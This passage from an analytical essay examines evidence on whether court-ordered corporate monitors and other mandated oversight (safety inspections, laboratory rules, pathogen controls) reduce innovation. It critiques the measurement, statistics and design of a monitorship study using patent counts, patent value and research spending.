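Most of the remaining return, R, has nothing to do with the patent. Kogan and colleagues treat it as the sum of the patent's contribution, v, which can't be negative, and unrelated noise. Share prices move only slightly more around grants than at other times, and from this difference they estimate that patents account for roughly 1.45 percent of the variation in returns. They call this fraction δ. Their estimate of the patent's contribution, given the return, is

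E[v|R] = δR + √δ × σ × φ(x)/Φ(x), where x = √δ × R/σ

Here σ is the typical size of the noise in that company's returns that year, φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the area under that curve to the left of x.

The next step allows for the fact that investors already half expected the grant. The office approved about 56 percent of applications in the 1990s, so on average the share price already included 56 percent of the patent's value and rose by only the other 44 percent. Kogan and colleagues therefore divide by 0.44. If a company receives several patents on the same day, they split the total equally:

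patent value = (1/0.44) × (1/N) × E[v|R] × M

N is the number of patents the company received that day, and M is its stock market value the day before. The company's total for a year is the sum of the values of all the patents it received that year.

The table applies the formula to a hypothetical company worth $10 billion that receives one patent. The noise in its three-day returns is 4 percent, about the average variation in the real data.

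| Three-day return, less the market's | Part attributed to the patent | Estimated patent value |
|---|---|---|
| −2% | 0.37% | $85 million |
| 0% | 0.38% | $87 million |
| +2% | 0.40% | $90 million |
| +20% | 0.51% | $116 million |

The return is a weak signal of a patent's value, so the estimate depends mainly on the company's size and how much its share price normally varies. If the company's market value fell to $7 billion, the same patent with the same return would have an estimated value 30 percent lower. A monitored firm's shares might fall because investors expect more penalties, and the estimated value of its patents would then fall too, even if its inventions were just as good.

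The formula's estimates are still informative. Kogan and colleagues found that patents with higher estimated values later received more citations. When they gave each patent a random grant date within the same year and repeated the calculation 500 times, the relationship vanished in their most demanding comparison. They are less sure of the dollar amounts. They concede that their median estimate of $3.2 million per patent, in 1982 prices, seems a bit high, since European inventors in a survey valued about two-thirds of patents at less than €1 million.

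Patent value measures what a patent is worth to its owner, not its benefit to society. A patent on a small technical advance may be worth a great deal if it keeps competitors out of the market. The estimate also leaves out what customers gain from the product and what other inventors learn from it. Kogan and colleagues found that companies tended to shrink relative to others when their competitors' patents were worth more, so some of the private value probably comes at rivals' expense.

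### Research spending

Research intensity, which is research and development spending divided by total assets, measures what a company puts into innovation. It can fall as soon as managers cut a budget, whereas a patent count may take years to reflect the cut. Both measures can fall merely because the company has stopped its weak projects.

Brav and colleagues note that research spending is missing for more than half the observations in the standard database of US company accounts. A company may leave the figure blank because it did no research or because it didn't list the cost separately. *Mismeasuring innovation around the world* finds that the gaps follow predictable patterns and that leaving out companies that don't report distorts the results. In the monitorship study, Gallo and colleagues had patent data for 2,862 company-years but research spending for only 1,759 of them.

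The ratio of research spending to assets also changes when assets change. Suppose a company with assets of $1 billion spends $50 million a year on research, a research intensity of 5 percent. If it sells a factory and its assets fall to $800 million, its research intensity rises to 6.25 percent with no change in research spending. If it also cuts research to $40 million, its intensity returns to 5 percent, so the ratio doesn't show the cut. Buying another company can have the opposite effect, lowering the ratio even though research hasn't been cut.

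### When research spending and patents disagree

A real example comes from hedge fund activism, in which a fund buys a stake in a company and presses its managers to change course, often publicly. Brav and colleagues studied companies that activists targeted from 1994 to 2007 and that had already filed patents and reported research spending. They matched each one with a company in the same industry of similar size, profitability and stock market valuation, then compared the two groups from five years before the campaign to five years after.

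Research spending at companies targeted by activists fell by $11 million a year relative to the others, about 20 percent of the average. Research spending as a share of assets barely changed, because assets also shrank. But the targeted companies applied for about 15 percent more patents, and each patent received about 15 percent more citations. Depending on the measure, a researcher could report that activists reduced innovation, increased it or had little effect on it.

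The targeted companies seem to have used their research money better. The increase in patents came mainly from companies that had been working in many fields and then concentrated on the ones they knew best. They sold more of the patents that fitted poorly with the rest of their work. The inventors who stayed became more productive than inventors at similar companies, and those who left did better at their new employers.

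Activists choose their targets, so they may have picked companies that were about to improve. Brav and colleagues found similar results in hostile campaigns, where managers resisted the fund's demands and so were unlikely to have planned the same changes. They also found that companies where a fund switched from passive to activist investor improved relative to those where the fund stayed passive. These tests make it more likely that activism caused the improvement, but funds may still have intervened when they saw an opportunity coming.

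Brav and colleagues also compared share price reactions to patents that companies had applied for before the activist arrived. Share prices rose by 0.31 to 0.45 percentage points more if the patent office granted the patent shortly after the campaign began rather than shortly before. The inventions were comparable, so investors apparently expected the company to make better use of them after the campaign began. If investors expected a company to make worse use of its inventions after a monitor arrived, patent value, as measured by share prices, could fall before the quality of research did.

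### Companies with few or no patents

The estimate of 15 percent more patents is less precise than it looks. The targeted companies applied for an average of only 1.27 patents in the year of the campaign, and Brav and colleagues calculated the change from the logarithm of one plus the number of patents. They got a similar result with a method designed for counts. Gallo and colleagues use the same logarithm for patent counts and patent value, so its peculiarities also affect the evidence on monitors.

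Researchers use logarithms so that a few very large companies don't determine the result. On a logarithmic scale, a fall from 1,000 patents to 500 is the same size as a fall from 10 to 5. But zero has no logarithm, and many companies have years without a patent. Adding one to every count avoids this problem but distorts small counts.

| Change in patents | Actual fall | Change in log of one plus the count | Fall that this seems to imply |
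|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 500 | 50% | −0.692 | 50% |
| 10 to 5 | 50% | −0.606 | 45% |
| 2 to 1 | 50% | −0.405 | 33% |
| 1 to 0 | 100% | −0.693 | 50% |

A small company that loses its only patent affects the average as much as a large company that loses 500. The estimate could therefore show a large decline when only a handful of patents are lost, or almost no decline when one major inventor stops work, because it is only one company among many.

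*Logs with zeros?* (Chen and Roth, 2022) shows that the result also depends on the units. If a company's annual patent value rises from nothing to $1 million, the logarithm of one plus the value rises by 0.693 when the value is measured in millions of dollars and by 13.8 when it is measured in dollars. The units hardly matter for a company whose patent value falls from $100 million to $50 million, since the change is −0.683 in millions and −0.693 in dollars.

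Chen and Roth prove that if a policy changes the share of companies at zero, a researcher can make the estimate any size by choosing the units. Multiplying the figures by a large number a changes the estimate by about log(a) times the policy's effect on the share of companies above zero. So if monitors caused 5 percent of companies to stop patenting, measuring patent value in thousands of dollars instead of millions would make the estimated decline larger by about 0.35.

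This happens in published research. Chen and Roth took ten papers from a leading economics journal that had used a similar transformation, multiplied the outcome by 100, as if converting dollars to cents, and repeated the calculations. In five of the papers, the estimate changed by more than 100 percent. Another study examined how a tariff cut affected bribes to customs officers in trade between Mozambique and South Africa. The estimate was −3.7 with bribes measured in Mozambican currency and −0.11 with bribes measured in thousands of dollars.

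To estimate a percentage effect, it is better to compare the average outcome in each group. The average bribe on goods with lower tariffs fell from 10,527 to 465 in Mozambican currency, while the average on other goods fell by 75 percent. If the first average had also fallen by 75 percent, it would have been about 2,602. The actual figure was 82 percent lower, a result that would be the same in any currency. Poisson regression can make this calculation and also adjust for other differences between the groups. It assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same percentage. When one group starts with far more patents, this is more plausible than assuming that both would have changed by the same number of patents.

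Chen and Roth suggest two other approaches. Researchers can state how much weight they give to a change from zero patents to one, so that the weight doesn't depend on the units of measurement. Or they can separately estimate the effect of oversight on whether companies file any patents and its effect on the number filed by companies that would file some with or without oversight. Researchers can't observe which companies those are, so the second estimate is usually a range, which may be too wide to be useful.

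The percentage change in the average is the right measure for estimating how many inventions society lost, even though the largest patent holders will dominate it. Estimating the effect on an ordinary company requires a measure that gives smaller companies more weight.

### Following companies over time

A single average for all the years after oversight can hide whether the effect is fading or growing. Suppose patents are 60 percent below normal in the first year after a monitor leaves, 30 percent below in the second and back to normal in the third. The average loss is 30 percent. It would also be 30 percent if the order were reversed and the loss grew from zero to 60 percent. Gallo and colleagues report one estimate for the whole period after the agreement, which can't distinguish between these cases.

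A convincing study would estimate the gap between monitored and comparison firms separately for each year. Chen and Roth give a version of Poisson regression that does this. In simplified form:

expected patents = exp(λ_t + γD + β_r D)

D is 1 for monitored firms and 0 for comparison firms. The term λ_t captures whatever affects both groups in calendar year t, and γ is the gap between them just before the monitor arrives. The main estimate is β_r, the additional gap r years after arrival. For example, a β_r of −0.22 in the third year would mean that patents were about 20 percent lower than expected. The estimates for the years before arrival should be close to zero, since the monitor can't have caused a gap that was already widening. Monitorships vary in length, so a second set of estimates should use years since the monitor's departure.

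Brav and colleagues found that patenting at targeted and matched companies followed similar paths for three years before the activist funds arrived, and that the difference became statistically significant in the second year afterwards. That delay makes it less likely that the funds had merely chosen companies with patent applications almost ready to file.

The same plot for research spending would help explain any fall in patents. If spending fell soon after the monitor arrived and patents fell two years later, the company probably cut its research. If patents fell while spending held steady, the company might have become less productive, turned to longer projects or started keeping its inventions secret. Citations and the share of patents in unfamiliar fields could help distinguish these possibilities.

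The data must also cover enough years after the monitor leaves. Suppose that in 2015, the last year of its monitorship, a company cancels a project that would have led to a patent application in 2017. The patent office would have granted the patent in about 2019, so a researcher with data on grants up to 2018 could not detect the loss. To follow patent applications for five years after the monitor left, the researcher would need data on grants until at least 2022 or 2023. Studies of drug and medical companies may need to run even longer. When Brav and colleagues checked how quickly research spending led to patents, they found a link lasting beyond a year only in chemicals and health-related industries.

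Some companies will disappear during such a long period, usually because another company buys them. If the weakest monitored firms are the ones that disappear, the survivors will make the recovery look better than it was. Researchers should check whether monitored and comparison firms drop out at similar rates, as Brav and colleagues did.

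## What happened to patents and research spending at monitored firms

While their prosecution agreements were in force, monitored firms patented about as much as would be expected from the comparison firms. After the agreements ended, they applied for about 43 percent fewer patents than expected. Gallo and colleagues take this as evidence that monitors reduce innovation. However, the 43 percent estimate is imprecise, and most of the gap in research spending between monitored and comparison firms had opened before the monitors arrived.

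### Which companies got a monitor

Gallo and colleagues took their cases from the Corporate Prosecution Registry, a database that Duke University and the University of Virginia maintain. They kept only agreements with companies that were listed in the United States at the time of signing. If a parent company and its subsidiary signed separate agreements over the same offense, the researchers counted the two as one. Of the resulting 193 agreements, 59 (31 percent) required a monitor.

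They then estimated how each feature of a case changed the probability that prosecutors would require a monitor, holding the other features constant. The ranges below come from several versions of the calculation.

| Feature of the case | Change in the probability of a monitor |
|---|---|
| The company disclosed its own wrongdoing | 19 to 22 percentage points lower |
| The penalty was among the largest tenth, not the smallest | 33 to 42 points higher |
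| The agreement ordered changes to the board | 22 to 28 points higher |
| The agreement required continuing cooperation | 15 to 36 points higher |
| Independent directors' share of the board was 10 points larger | 4 to 6 points lower |

Monitors therefore went to companies with worse offenses and weaker boards, but the recorded features of the agreements explain only 17 to 28 percent of the variation in who got a monitor. The rest may depend on the preferences of individual prosecutors, which would make assignment partly a matter of luck and the comparison fairer, or on things prosecutors noticed about a company that the researchers could not record, which would make the comparison less fair.

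The two groups also had different mixes of industries. Based on the study's industry figures, 30 of the 59 monitored firms (51 percent) were in health care, business equipment, manufacturing, chemicals or consumer durables such as cars, where companies patent heavily. Of the 134 comparison firms, 47 (35 percent) were in these industries. Financial companies made up 19 percent of the monitored group and 28 percent of the comparison group.

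This matters because the study adjusts for changes that affect all companies in a given year, but not for changes within an industry. If patenting slowed at every drug company in the 2010s, for example, the average would fall more for monitored firms than for comparison firms, and the difference would look like an effect of monitors.

### How the study compares the two groups

Gallo and colleagues divide each company's history into four periods. The baseline runs until the misconduct ended. The next period lasts from then until the company signed its agreement. The third covers the years when the agreement was in force, and the last covers the years afterwards, up to 2019. In simplified form, their regression is

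y = firm + year + controls + b₁Before + b₂During + b₃After + M × (g₁Before + g₂During + g₃After)

Here y is the measure of innovation, and M is 1 for monitored firms and 0 for comparison firms. Before, During and After are each 1 in the period they name and 0 otherwise. The firm term removes permanent differences between firms, and the year term removes changes common to all firms. The b terms measure how comparison firms changed from their baseline, and the g terms measure how much more or less monitored firms changed than comparison firms did. The estimates of interest are g₂ and g₃.

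The controls include the company's assets, debt, profitability and stock market valuation. If a monitor causes a company to shrink and the company cuts its patenting in proportion, adjusting for assets attributes some of the lost patents to the company's smaller size instead of to the monitor.

The baseline also matters because it includes the years of misconduct. A company that won contracts by paying bribes may have had more money for research than it would have had otherwise. Its research might then fall when the bribery stopped, with or without a monitor. Comparison firms had also broken the law, but monitored firms tended to have committed worse offenses and may have had more illegal income to lose.

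The study appears to treat the end of the agreement as the date the monitor left, since it reports the same average length, 31 months, and the same spread for monitorships and for the agreements that required them. If some monitors left early, as happened at several companies after the Justice Department's 2025 review, the study would count some years without a monitor as monitored years. That would make differences between the monitored period and the period afterward harder to detect.

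The sample also contains few firms whose overseer left recently. A 30-month agreement signed in mid-2017 ran until the end of 2019, when the data stop, so the estimates for the period after oversight come almost entirely from firms that signed before mid-2017.

Mergers also complicate the patent counts, since forty-one of the firms made acquisitions or merged during the sample period. Gallo and colleagues explain in detail how they assigned legal violations after a merger, but the main text has no similar explanation for patents. If a monitored firm sold a research division, its patent count might fall even though the division's scientists kept inventing for the new owner.

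### The estimates

The table gives the additional change at monitored firms, measured from the baseline. The t-statistic, in parentheses, is the estimate divided by its standard error, which measures how much the estimate could vary by chance. An estimate is significant at the 5 percent level if its t-statistic is beyond about 1.96 in either direction, and at the 10 percent level if it is beyond about 1.65.

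| Measure | Before the agreement | During the agreement | After the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent count (logarithm) | −0.064 (−0.30) | −0.073 (−0.26) | −0.569 (−1.78) |
| Patent value (logarithm) | −0.299 (−0.99) | −0.185 (−0.46) | −0.824 (−1.68) |
| Research intensity | −0.009 (−1.64) | −0.011 (−1.70) | −0.012 (−1.57) |

The patent estimates are logarithms of one plus the count or value, so they convert only roughly to percentages:

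e^(−0.569) − 1 = −0.43

e^(−0.824) − 1 = −0.56

During the agreements, monitored firms' patent counts were 7 percent lower than expected, and the value of their patents was 17 percent lower. Afterwards, patent counts were about 43 percent lower than expected and patent value about 56 percent lower. Research intensity was 1.1 percentage points lower during the agreements and 1.2 points lower afterwards.

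Gallo and colleagues give the 56 percent figure for patent value, but they write that monitored firms "apply for 43 fewer patents". This should probably read 43 percent, though it could be correct if the average firm would otherwise have applied for about 100 patents. The main text doesn't report the average number of patents. Multiplying 43 patents by 59 companies is therefore not a reliable way to estimate how many inventions society lost.

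The abstract describes "a persistent reduction in innovation", but "delayed" would be more accurate for patents, because according to the main text, monitored firms were no less innovative while the monitor was there. Research intensity was lower both during the monitor's presence and afterward, but the later estimate is not statistically significant even at the 10 percent level.

The study also doesn't report how many monitored firms had any patents. A bank that never files patents provides no evidence on whether monitors reduce patenting. Since 11 of the 59 monitored firms were financial companies and others were in retailing or telecommunications, the patent results may depend on a few dozen companies.

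### How precise the estimates are

Neither patent estimate for the later period is significant at the 5 percent level. The 95 percent confidence intervals below show the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data. The paper does not report these intervals, which are calculated from its coefficients and t-statistics.

| Estimate | Best guess | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Patent count, during | −7% | −46% to +60% |
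| Patent count, after | −43% | −70% to +6% |
| Patent value, during | −17% | −62% to +83% |
| Patent value, after | −56% | −83% to +15% |

The interval for the later patent count consists mostly of losses, many of them severe, which is some evidence of harm, but it also includes a small increase. The estimates for the monitored years are even less precise and are consistent with a loss of nearly half. The paper does not report a test of whether the effect after the agreement differed from the effect during it.

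Imprecise studies tend to exaggerate the effects they find. The standard error for the later patent count is about 0.32 log points, so an estimated fall has to reach about 0.53 log points, or 41 percent, to be significant at the 10 percent level. If monitors really reduced patenting by 15 percent, a study of this size would usually find nothing significant, and any significant decline it did find would be at least 2.7 times the true one. The study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the 5 percent level only if the true fall were about 59 percent or more.

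How far the result should change someone's mind therefore depends on what they expected. Suppose a reader thought beforehand that a monitor was about as likely to raise patenting as to lower it, with a two-in-three chance that the effect was between an 18 percent fall and a 22 percent rise. On a logarithmic scale, that is an expected effect of zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. The usual way to combine this expectation with the study's estimate is to multiply the estimate by

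0.2² / (0.2² + 0.32²) = 0.28

The reader's best guess becomes −0.16, a fall in later patenting of about 15 percent. A reader who started out much less certain, with a standard deviation of 0.5, would guess a fall of about 33 percent. Both now have reason to think that monitors probably reduce later patenting, but not to take 43 percent as their best guess.

Three of the nine estimates in the main table are statistically significant at the 10 percent level. If monitors had no effect and the estimates were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 61 percent, and the chance of three or more would be about 5 percent. But the estimates aren't independent, because they come from the same companies and use the same baseline. If monitored firms happened to be unusually inventive in the baseline years, all nine estimates would be negative, and three significant results would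 be weaker evidence of an effect.

Innovation was also a secondary question for Gallo and colleagues, who set out to study violations of the law and report the patent results among their additional analyses. A summary of the paper's March 2021 version from Chicago Booth, the business school where Tomy works, does not mention innovation. The researchers may have added the analysis later, or the summary may have left it out. Either way, the patent result is better treated as a finding to test again, since the study was not designed around it.

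### The gap before the agreements

Monitored firms had begun to fall behind on research spending before they signed their agreements. Their research intensity was 0.9 percentage points lower than expected between the end of the misconduct and the agreement, and 1.1 points lower during the agreement, so only 0.2 points of the gap appeared once the monitor was in place.

For a company with $10 billion in assets, the gap in research spending during the agreement would be $110 million a year. About $90 million of that gap would have existed before the monitor arrived. The company might have cut research because it expected a monitor, but it might also have been saving for a large penalty or replacing the managers responsible for the offense. In 37 percent of cases, monitored firms had removed employees or officers over the offense before signing the agreement, compared with 25 percent for comparison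 firms.

The estimates before and during the agreement are nearly the same, but the one during the agreement is significant at the 10 percent level (t = −1.70), while the one before it just misses (t = −1.64). A reader who looks only for significant results would conclude that the decline began with the monitor.

Gallo and colleagues suggest that lower research spending during the monitorship may help explain why patents fell later. But most of the drop in spending came before the monitor arrived. The spending estimates also cover fewer companies than the patent estimates, so the companies that cut spending may not be the ones whose patents fell.

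This objection applies less to the patent count. The gap before the agreement was only about 6 percent, and adjusting for it reduces the later fall from 43 percent to about 40 percent. However, the estimate of the earlier gap is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from a 38 percent fall to a 43 percent rise, so it can't rule out a decline that was already well under way.

The gap before the agreement matters more for patent value, where it was more than a third of the later gap, measured in logarithms. Subtracting it reduces the later fall in patent value from 56 percent to about 41 percent, almost the same as the fall in the patent count.

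This weakens one of the study's conclusions. Because value fell more than the number of patents, Gallo and colleagues conclude that monitored firms' later patents were also less innovative. The figures imply that the average value of a patent was about 22 percent lower than expected after the agreement. But it was already about 21 percent lower before the agreement, so hardly any of the decline appeared after the monitor came. (Subtracting logarithms of one plus a number gives only approximate results.)

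The study's patent counts and value totals for the same year may also cover different patents, which makes them harder to compare. The study counts patents by application year, but its value totals may use the grant date, as the original method does.

### Rising patents at the comparison firms

Most of the later gap comes from an increase at the comparison firms. The regression estimates below show how each group changed from its own baseline, after allowing for changes common to all companies in a given year. The percentages are again calculated from the published coefficients.

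| Measure, after the agreement | Comparison firms | Monitored firms |
|---|---|---|
| Patent count | +54% | −13% |
| Patent value | +67% | −27% |
| Research intensity | +0.6 percentage points | −0.6 percentage points |

Monitored firms produced somewhat fewer patents than before, while similar firms without monitors produced many more. On a logarithmic scale, the increase at these comparison firms accounts for about three-quarters of the gap in patent counts and five-eighths of the gap in patent value.

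A difference-in-differences estimate can be correct even if most of the difference comes from the comparison group. If monitored firms would have matched that group's 54 percent increase in patenting without monitors, then monitoring prevented that growth. But this hypothetical growth is harder to establish than an observed fall in patenting. A few fast-growing technology companies could have produced much of the comparison group's increase, and there is little reason to think a monitored oil company or medical device maker would have grown the same way.

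The estimates of how much each group changed are less reliable than the estimate of the difference between them. Every company in the sample signed an agreement at some point, so there are no companies untouched by prosecution to provide a baseline for each year. The regression can separate the effect of the calendar year from the effect of time since the agreement only through differences in when companies signed. The increase in patent counts at comparison firms is also not statistically significant (t = 1.50).

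Each company's patent counts would help to show whether monitoring explains the gap in patenting between monitored and comparison firms. The result would be more convincing if most comparison firms increased their patenting and most monitored firms did not. If removing two or three companies made the gap disappear, the result would be weak evidence about the effect of monitors.

### Could the monitored firms have declined anyway?

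To defend the comparison, Gallo and colleagues point to the policy shifts between administrations and to the two groups' similar size, debt and profitability.

The timing of an agreement seems to affect whether a company got a monitor, which gives some support to the point about policy. Accounting for the year of the agreement raises the share of the variation explained from 18 percent to 26 percent. But the study doesn't use these policy shifts directly. To do that, it would compare all the companies that signed when prosecutors favored monitors with all those that signed when they didn't, whether or not each company got one. Companies have little control over which administration handles their case. Within an administration, though, prosecutors still chose which companies needed a monitor, and those choices affect the study's comparison.

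The similarities between the companies are only partly reassuring, because Gallo and colleagues did not compare patents or research spending. Two drug companies can have the same assets and profits while one has many new medicines in development and the other has almost none. The firm term in the regression removes constant differences between companies, but it can't account for a company whose research was already producing fewer new ideas.

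The study's main analysis, on violations, is much better protected against the possibility that other differences between firms explain the result. Gallo and colleagues matched monitored and comparison firms by choosing companies with similar traits, by giving more weight to the comparison firms that most resembled monitored ones, and by pairing agreements with similar wording. They also plotted violations year by year and found no clear difference in trend before the agreements. They calculated that unrecorded differences would have to be between 2 and 32 times as strong as the recorded ones, depending on the assumptions, to explain away the whole effect.

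The main text reports none of these checks for patents. It cites eight tables in the study's online appendix, which it describes as covering matching quality, further tests on violations, corporate culture, restructuring charges and penalties, but it describes none as a test of the patent results. The evidence that selection did not distort the estimates for violations therefore doesn't apply to innovation. Matching could matter a great deal for patents because the groups differ in industry, and industry was not among the traits used for matching.

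Gallo and colleagues think monitored firms probably moved into less risky projects. The theories of managerial caution predict this, but the study does not measure risk. Patents would also fall if companies lost scientists, kept more inventions secret or sold a research division.

### The cost of the agreement itself

The monitor study leaves out any harm to firms from the prosecution agreement itself. *The Effect of Deferred Prosecution Agreements on Firm Performance* (De Franco, Small and Wahid, 2019), a preliminary working paper, examined that question by comparing 109 companies that had signed agreements to 496 that the government had prosecuted.

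Companies with agreements did worse than prosecuted companies. Their stock returns, adjusted for normal returns, were 15.5 percentage points lower by the end of the first year and 21.4 points lower by the end of the third. By then, their sales growth was also 11.2 points lower and their employment growth 11.0 points. De Franco and colleagues conclude that agreements do not seem to protect employees and other bystanders, although protecting them is one of the main reasons for using agreements.

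These results compare agreements with prosecutions, and only some agreements require a monitor, so they are not evidence about monitors. They are also subject to selection bias, because prosecutors are more likely to offer an agreement when they think a prosecution would do serious damage. The companies that sign may therefore be unusually fragile or have more to lose.

If agreements do slow a company's growth, an agreement and its monitor together may reduce innovation by more than the monitor study suggests, because the comparison firms' agreements would have slowed them too. But slower growth would make the 54 percent rise in patents at the comparison firms harder to explain. Companies targeted by activist hedge funds did patent more while they shrank, but they had an investor pressing them to concentrate on their best research.

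## What other kinds of mandated oversight did to research and output

Corporate monitors are rare, and the companies that get them have settled criminal cases. Inspectors, auditors and bank supervisors oversee ordinary organizations, and far more of them. In two studies of workplace inspections, a lottery helped decide which sites the inspectors visited. Both found almost no harm to business, but they measured jobs and sales, not research. The studies that measured research had no lottery, and their findings range from no clear drop in the number of scientific papers to a several-fold rise in the cost per paper.

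### Surprise inspections of dangerous workplaces

Safety inspectors often go where someone has just been hurt. Injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection, so a simple comparison would overstate how much inspections reduce injuries. California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, avoided this problem from 1996 to 2006 by randomly choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection.

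*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 others in the same industries and regions. It counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the companies' own logs, because inspectors often order a company to keep fuller logs, which can make injuries seem to rise after a visit.

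Injuries fell by 9.4 percent relative to the comparison companies, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The published 95 percent intervals appear to be in logarithms. Converted to percentages, they run from 2 to 16 percent for injuries and from 8 to 40 percent for costs. In testimony to Congress with the same title as the study, Levine (2012) added that the decline in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined. He also gave the results for business:

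| Outcome | Estimated change | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected companies had disappeared, compared with 5.6 percent of the others. That is about 18 companies against 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The employment figures suggest that any job losses were small. But the sales figures are consistent with a fall of 8 percent, which would badly hurt a small manufacturer.

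Safer workplaces also saved the companies money. Workers' compensation cost them an average of $25,253 a year, so a 26 percent reduction saved them about $6,600 a year. Levine put the total saving at $98,000 to $197,000 over five years, but that figure relies on a survey in which executives estimated how much an injury costs in lost production and other disruption. An overseer who prevents harm to people outside the company might not save the company money in this way.

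Levine described the study as a randomized trial, but the US Department of Labor classed it as nonexperimental and rated the evidence "moderate". The researchers didn't know the full list from which Cal/OSHA drew companies to inspect, so they chose comparison companies from all those that weren't inspected. Some of these may have been drawn but not inspected, since inspectors had some discretion. The two groups had similar injury rates and trends before the inspections, which makes a large error less likely.

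The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) chose some workplaces to inspect through a lottery that researchers could reconstruct. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, explain that each year OSHA listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates. Each local office entered the number it could inspect, and software picked that many at random. The workplaces didn't know they were on the list until an inspector arrived.

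The trial covered 13,251 workplaces on the lists from 2001 to 2010, over half of them in manufacturing. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the trial's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that workplaces picked by the lottery had 3 percent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. It reports no significant effect on sales, employment or survival.

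The injury result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The fall in patent counts after monitorships has almost the same p-value, about 0.075, but the injury result deserves more confidence because a lottery made the groups alike and the researchers had published their analysis plan in advance.

Johnson and colleagues (2023) report a larger benefit, with each inspection reducing serious injuries by 9 percent over five years. Part of the difference probably comes from inspections in the comparison group. Four years after the lottery, inspectors had visited 78 percent of the workplaces selected and 28 percent of those not selected. The lottery therefore raised the chance of a visit by only 50 percentage points, so a simple comparison of the two groups would show about half the effect of a visit.

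Both studies measure the effect of an inspection on companies that were already subject to safety rules and could be inspected at any time. If the rules themselves had discouraged companies from trying new processes, they would have done so equally in both groups, so the comparison would not show it. Neither study measured innovation, which would have been hard in a sample that included warehouses and nursing homes.

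### Safety rules in chemistry laboratories

In December 2008 Sheharbano Sangji, a research assistant in a chemistry laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, spilled a highly flammable compound that caught fire, and she died of her burns 18 days later. The accident led to the first criminal case against a university professor over laboratory safety. In response to the accident, the whole University of California system inspected laboratories more often, tightened procedures for dangerous chemicals and added training.

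Many scientists expected such measures to take time away from their research. Galasso, Luo and Zhu (2023), in *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity*, tested this using publications from 592 of the system's chemistry laboratories from 2004 to 2017. They compared "wet" laboratories, which experiment with chemical and biological substances, with "dry" ones, which do theoretical and computer work and which the new rules should have barely affected.

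After 2008, the wet laboratories published about 3 percent fewer papers a year than expected, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from zero. A laboratory that would otherwise publish ten papers a year would lose roughly one paper every three years. Publication trends in the wet laboratories and the comparison group had been similar before the accident.

The rules changed what some chemists worked on. Laboratories that had relied heavily on dangerous chemicals cut back on flammable compounds and on hazardous compounds that were new to them. Their more hazardous projects also stayed closer to their earlier work, although their research as a whole did not seem to change direction. A count of papers would miss this kind of caution, which the theory of exploration predicts when failure has worse consequences.

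The university tightened the rules, so the oversight came from outside the laboratory but within the institution. The accident also made professors more afraid of injuries and prosecution, and the study can't separate the effect of that fear from the effects of the inspections and training. Longer working hours may partly explain why publications didn't fall.

Stricter safety doesn't always have so little effect on output. Galasso and colleagues cite a study of mines that linked safety improvements after disasters to an 11 percent fall in productivity.

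### Permission to handle dangerous pathogens

Scientists in the United States need the government's permission to work with anthrax or Ebola. The controls began after a man in Ohio with ties to a white supremacist group ordered three vials of plague bacteria by mail in 1995, as Morse (2015) recounts in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* No law barred him from having them, so prosecutors convicted him of wire fraud instead. A rule that took effect in 1997 required laboratories to register if they shipped or received certain pathogens.

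In 2001 someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail and killed five people. Congress then extended its controls on listed pathogens to every laboratory that possessed them. These laboratories must now register, allow government inspections, limit access to people with a legitimate need, and submit those people's fingerprints for background checks. By the end of 2012 the controls covered more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people.

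Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the new rules didn't cover, as a control. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million of US funding, before | After | Increase in cost per paper |
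|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on the control organism also became more expensive. Dividing by that increase to remove the general trend leaves a rise in cost of about 3.7 times for anthrax research and 1.5 times for Ebola research.

The number of papers per year still rose after 2002, as did the number of scientists writing them and the rate at which new scientists joined the field. Paper counts alone would suggest that the period was good for research, but the number of papers per dollar suggests a severe loss.

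Papers per dollar also fall when money arrives faster than scientists can use it, and funding for these pathogens rose sharply after the anthrax letters. For example, if a field's annual funding rose from $1 million to $10 million and its output from 17 papers to 51, its papers per million dollars would fall from 17 to 5.1 without any new rule. Comparison with the control organism corrects for this only if that organism's funding grew as quickly. Dias and colleagues themselves consider the cost figures uncertain.

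Scientists' accounts support part of the increase. Elizabeth Casman, who led the research, told The Scientist magazine that some interviewees said paperwork made their work take twice as long. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* also reports her saying that money had gone on guards, cameras and walls. Researchers had to record exact volumes even when they moved a sample from one container to another. Lisa Hensley, a US Army virologist, recalled waiting about a month for access to a top-security laboratory in 1998. By the time of Grant's article, new staff waited six to nine months just to enter the laboratory where they would train for top-security work.

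By a rough calculation, these delays could explain all of the increase in cost per paper for Ebola but less than half of the increase for anthrax. On a three-year project, waiting nine months instead of one leaves 27 months for work instead of 35, which makes each working month about 30 percent more expensive. If the work then takes twice as long, each paper costs 2.6 times as much. The rest of the increase for anthrax most likely came from spending on security and the surge in funding.

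Dias and colleagues also found that authors left the field at a higher rate after 2002, but found no such increase for the control organism. The evidence on foreign collaboration is mixed. Casman told the magazine that the rules had inhibited it, but joint papers with foreign scientists increased for Ebola. Such papers decreased for anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria, which is odd because the rules should have affected that work least.

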